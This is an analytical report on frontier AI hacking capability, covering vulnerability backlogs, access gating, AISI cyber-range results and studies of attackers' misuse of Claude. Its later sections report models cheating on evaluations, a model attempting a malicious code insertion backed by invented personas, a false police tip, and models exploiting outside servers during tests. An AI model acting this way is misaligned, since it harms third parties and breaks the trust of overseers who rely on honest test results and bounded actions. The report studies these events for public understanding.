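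Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. They confirmed 94.2% of those as real, including bugs someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers may never fix. Another 3,225 reports, well over half of the total sent, went to maintainers without this outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. That gets reports out sooner but leaves more of the sorting to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

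Schneier's complaint about missing details is weaker now that Anthropic has published dozens of findings, including flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. But the records were still incomplete about five months into the project. Garrity found 421 patches on the dashboard and only 202 in the ledger that should document them.

Patching goes much faster when an organisation is fixing its own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, businesses used an older public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who have to understand a stranger's report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. AI can help, and Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving the model automatic checks for whether the bug still occurs and whether the program still works. They still want a person to review every patch, so extra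 model credits relieve only part of the shortage.

The backlog does not by itself help attackers as long as the reports stay private, because the flaws existed before Claude found them. But other people can find them too. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker with a comparable model could find the same flaws. Each month of delay therefore shortens the head start, even before the patch gap begins.

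So the case for early access is strongest for companies that can repair their own products and weakest for software that depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it said in June that it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing and fixing them.

### Who decides which defenders get access?

Restricting the model also gave Anthropic a great deal of influence over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI vets users for its less restricted models in a similar way. Both companies sell these models and also choose who gets the advantage of using them.

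Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Anthropic did say that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing organisations on this basis is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but outsiders can't check the choices without the list. It also favours large suppliers over, say, a single hospital, which has to hope that its suppliers pass on the benefit.

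Anthropic's best reply is that the restriction was temporary and has loosened. The August changes let smaller organisations benefit through products they already use. According to Anthropic (2026), the October rules let verified security professionals apply from any paid plan, though the company still decides who qualifies. In April it suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be a better place for such work.

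The US government has also shown that it can overrule the company. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Glasswing partners could still use Mythos Preview, but those that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to the newer model. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls.

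Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It said the directive did not meet that standard, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Whoever was right about the risk, a utility or hospital that builds its defences around a restricted American model now has to plan for losing access with almost no warning.

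## Outside tests, recorded attacks and the national security claim

Much of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it describes. The best outside check comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI's capture-the-flag challenges come in four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete any at the expert level before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time.

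Each challenge tests only a few skills, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can try a long attack safely. In one called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

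The simulated company has no security staff and none of the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test still covers stages of an attack that Anthropic's exploit tests left out.

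In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed "Cooling Tower", a range that focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing partners received the newer version, so AISI's April results understate the capabilities of the model they were using.

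Other models soon caught up with the April result. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

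Two later findings make these scores harder to interpret. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts that would not exist on a real network. AISI also tried several models on a defended test copy of its own research platform, and in two weeks it found and fixed several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. But its staff were using the models to look for faults, which is much easier than breaking in unnoticed.

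### How fast the abilities are growing and spreading

AISI has estimated much slower growth than the three-week doubling that Cheng and his co-authors found on smart contracts. AISI measures tasks by how long a human expert would take, then estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November estimate of every eight months. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

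Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a tight token limit. AISI also had to rely on experts' guesses for many of the human completion times. Still, its figure covers a range of hacking skills, so a doubling time of four or five months is the safer guide to the general rate before April 2026, though growth since then may have been faster.

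How soon others can get these abilities matters as much as how fast the best models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the "The Last Ones" range. A long run on that range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

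A similar delay after Mythos Preview would have put a comparable open model in August to November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat such a large jump. But GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says is similar to Mythos Preview, was out by early December, so the estimate seems to have been roughly right.

### What attackers have used Claude for

These tests show what a model can do when someone sets it up to attack. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied real misuse in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each account had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, but Cheng is not an author.

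Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About 67% used it to write malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers shifted somewhat from phishing, which helps them get into a network, to finding user accounts once inside.

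The risk score adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so it does not measure damage, and malware that nobody ever used can still score highly. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of attackers either. An account was included only if Anthropic noticed it, banned it and had enough detail to classify its methods. An attacker who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model privately or went unnoticed would not appear. Anthropic also sees only the part of an attack that passes through Claude. Someone might write malware with Claude and then break in with other tools, which would make AI look more confined to preparation than it is. Lateral movement may also be harder to spot, because it can look like an administrator's normal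 work.

The study is therefore good evidence that hundreds of attackers used AI at every stage of an attack, but it is a poor guide to how common such attacks are. It also ends before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot show what attackers would do with a model that strong.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers cases up to August 2026 involving models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. It argues that AI writing exploits at scale is a real danger, but that the greater risk is AI helping attackers work faster and with fewer resources throughout an attack. Cheng's team has concentrated on exploit writing. Both views can be right, because most public models were poor at writing exploits during the period of the mapping study, so attackers had good reason to use them for other things. That could change as stronger models spread.

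### Could the harm to national security be severe?

Cheng warned that the consequences for national security could be severe. There is strong evidence that the models have the necessary ability, but weaker evidence that attackers are using it for serious attacks. There is very little public evidence of how much damage such attacks have done.

The most relevant known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to hackers sponsored by the Chinese government. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary security-testing software. Claude then ran commands, exploited flaws and stole credentials, and people stepped in only at a few important moments. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 and write that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

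Outside researchers were less impressed. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that only a few of the dozens of attempted intrusions succeeded, and that Anthropic published too little detail for others to check its account fully. The low success rate is a fair reason not to call the model a master hacker, but it is less reassuring about national security, because a spy may need to get into only one important ministry. Outsiders can't tell how serious the harm was without knowing what the attackers took.

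The campaign took place months before Mythos Preview existed. A stronger model could plausibly make such attacks succeed more often and let less skilled groups carry them out. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) offers some support for the second possibility. The least skilled attackers in the study used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

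Some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is still some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about espionage, which victims may not discover for months.

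Cheng claimed only that the harm could be severe. The evidence supports that, but no one has shown that severe harm is likely. The risk is clearest for organisations with weak defences and slow updates, because AISI's ranges most closely resemble their networks. A power company whose staff watch for intruders may be much safer, but AISI has not published a test against such a network.

Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a tool able to find thousands of exploitable flaws has implications for national security, so Anthropic's judgment alone should not govern it.

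### Has Anthropic exaggerated?

Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are extraordinarily powerful, even when it is warning about them. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argues that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own products. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains, reasonably as of April, that Anthropic advertised thousands of vulnerabilities while the model's 244-page system card had no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

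Others doubt that finding more bugs changes much. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said his team already finds flaws every day and has a backlog it never fixes. He added that attackers can still get in by impersonating an employee's boss or an IT worker, a problem that Mythos does little to solve. AISI's advice partly supports him, since AISI recommends regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, which were all good practice long before Mythos Preview.

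The charge of exaggeration is most convincing about finding bugs. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing also brought a lot of new money for bug-hunting, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

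The charge is much weaker when applied to carrying out attacks. AISI designed its own ranges and found that Mythos Preview could finish an attack that no earlier model had completed. Epoch AI found a jump in exploit writing using about fifteen benchmarks, several of them from outside Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, goes a little too far in saying that AISI's analysis backs up Anthropic's claims about identifying vulnerabilities. AISI used networks with planted weaknesses, so its results provide little evidence of how many unknown flaws the model can find in real software.

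Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, raised a different objection in September 2026. In their MIT Technology Review article *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, they argue that the summer's AI hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They think talk of models running out of control shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

### When tests reach real people

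Several of that summer's incidents happened during safety tests. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into real systems at three organisations. The models were supposed to solve capture-the-flag challenges set up with Irregular, an outside testing company. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

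AISI had a more alarming incident the same month, in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In 10 of them, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

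Gebru and Bender are right that people made important mistakes. AISI had no live monitoring of the test, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable by the intended route. The prompt does not fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude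 Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Other Claude models had exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

The police never investigated the tip, because the notification went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not find it in its logs until 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable.

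Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. AISI chose tighter controls instead. It had allowed access because a human attacker would have it, so Anthropic's offline tests will be safer but less realistic.
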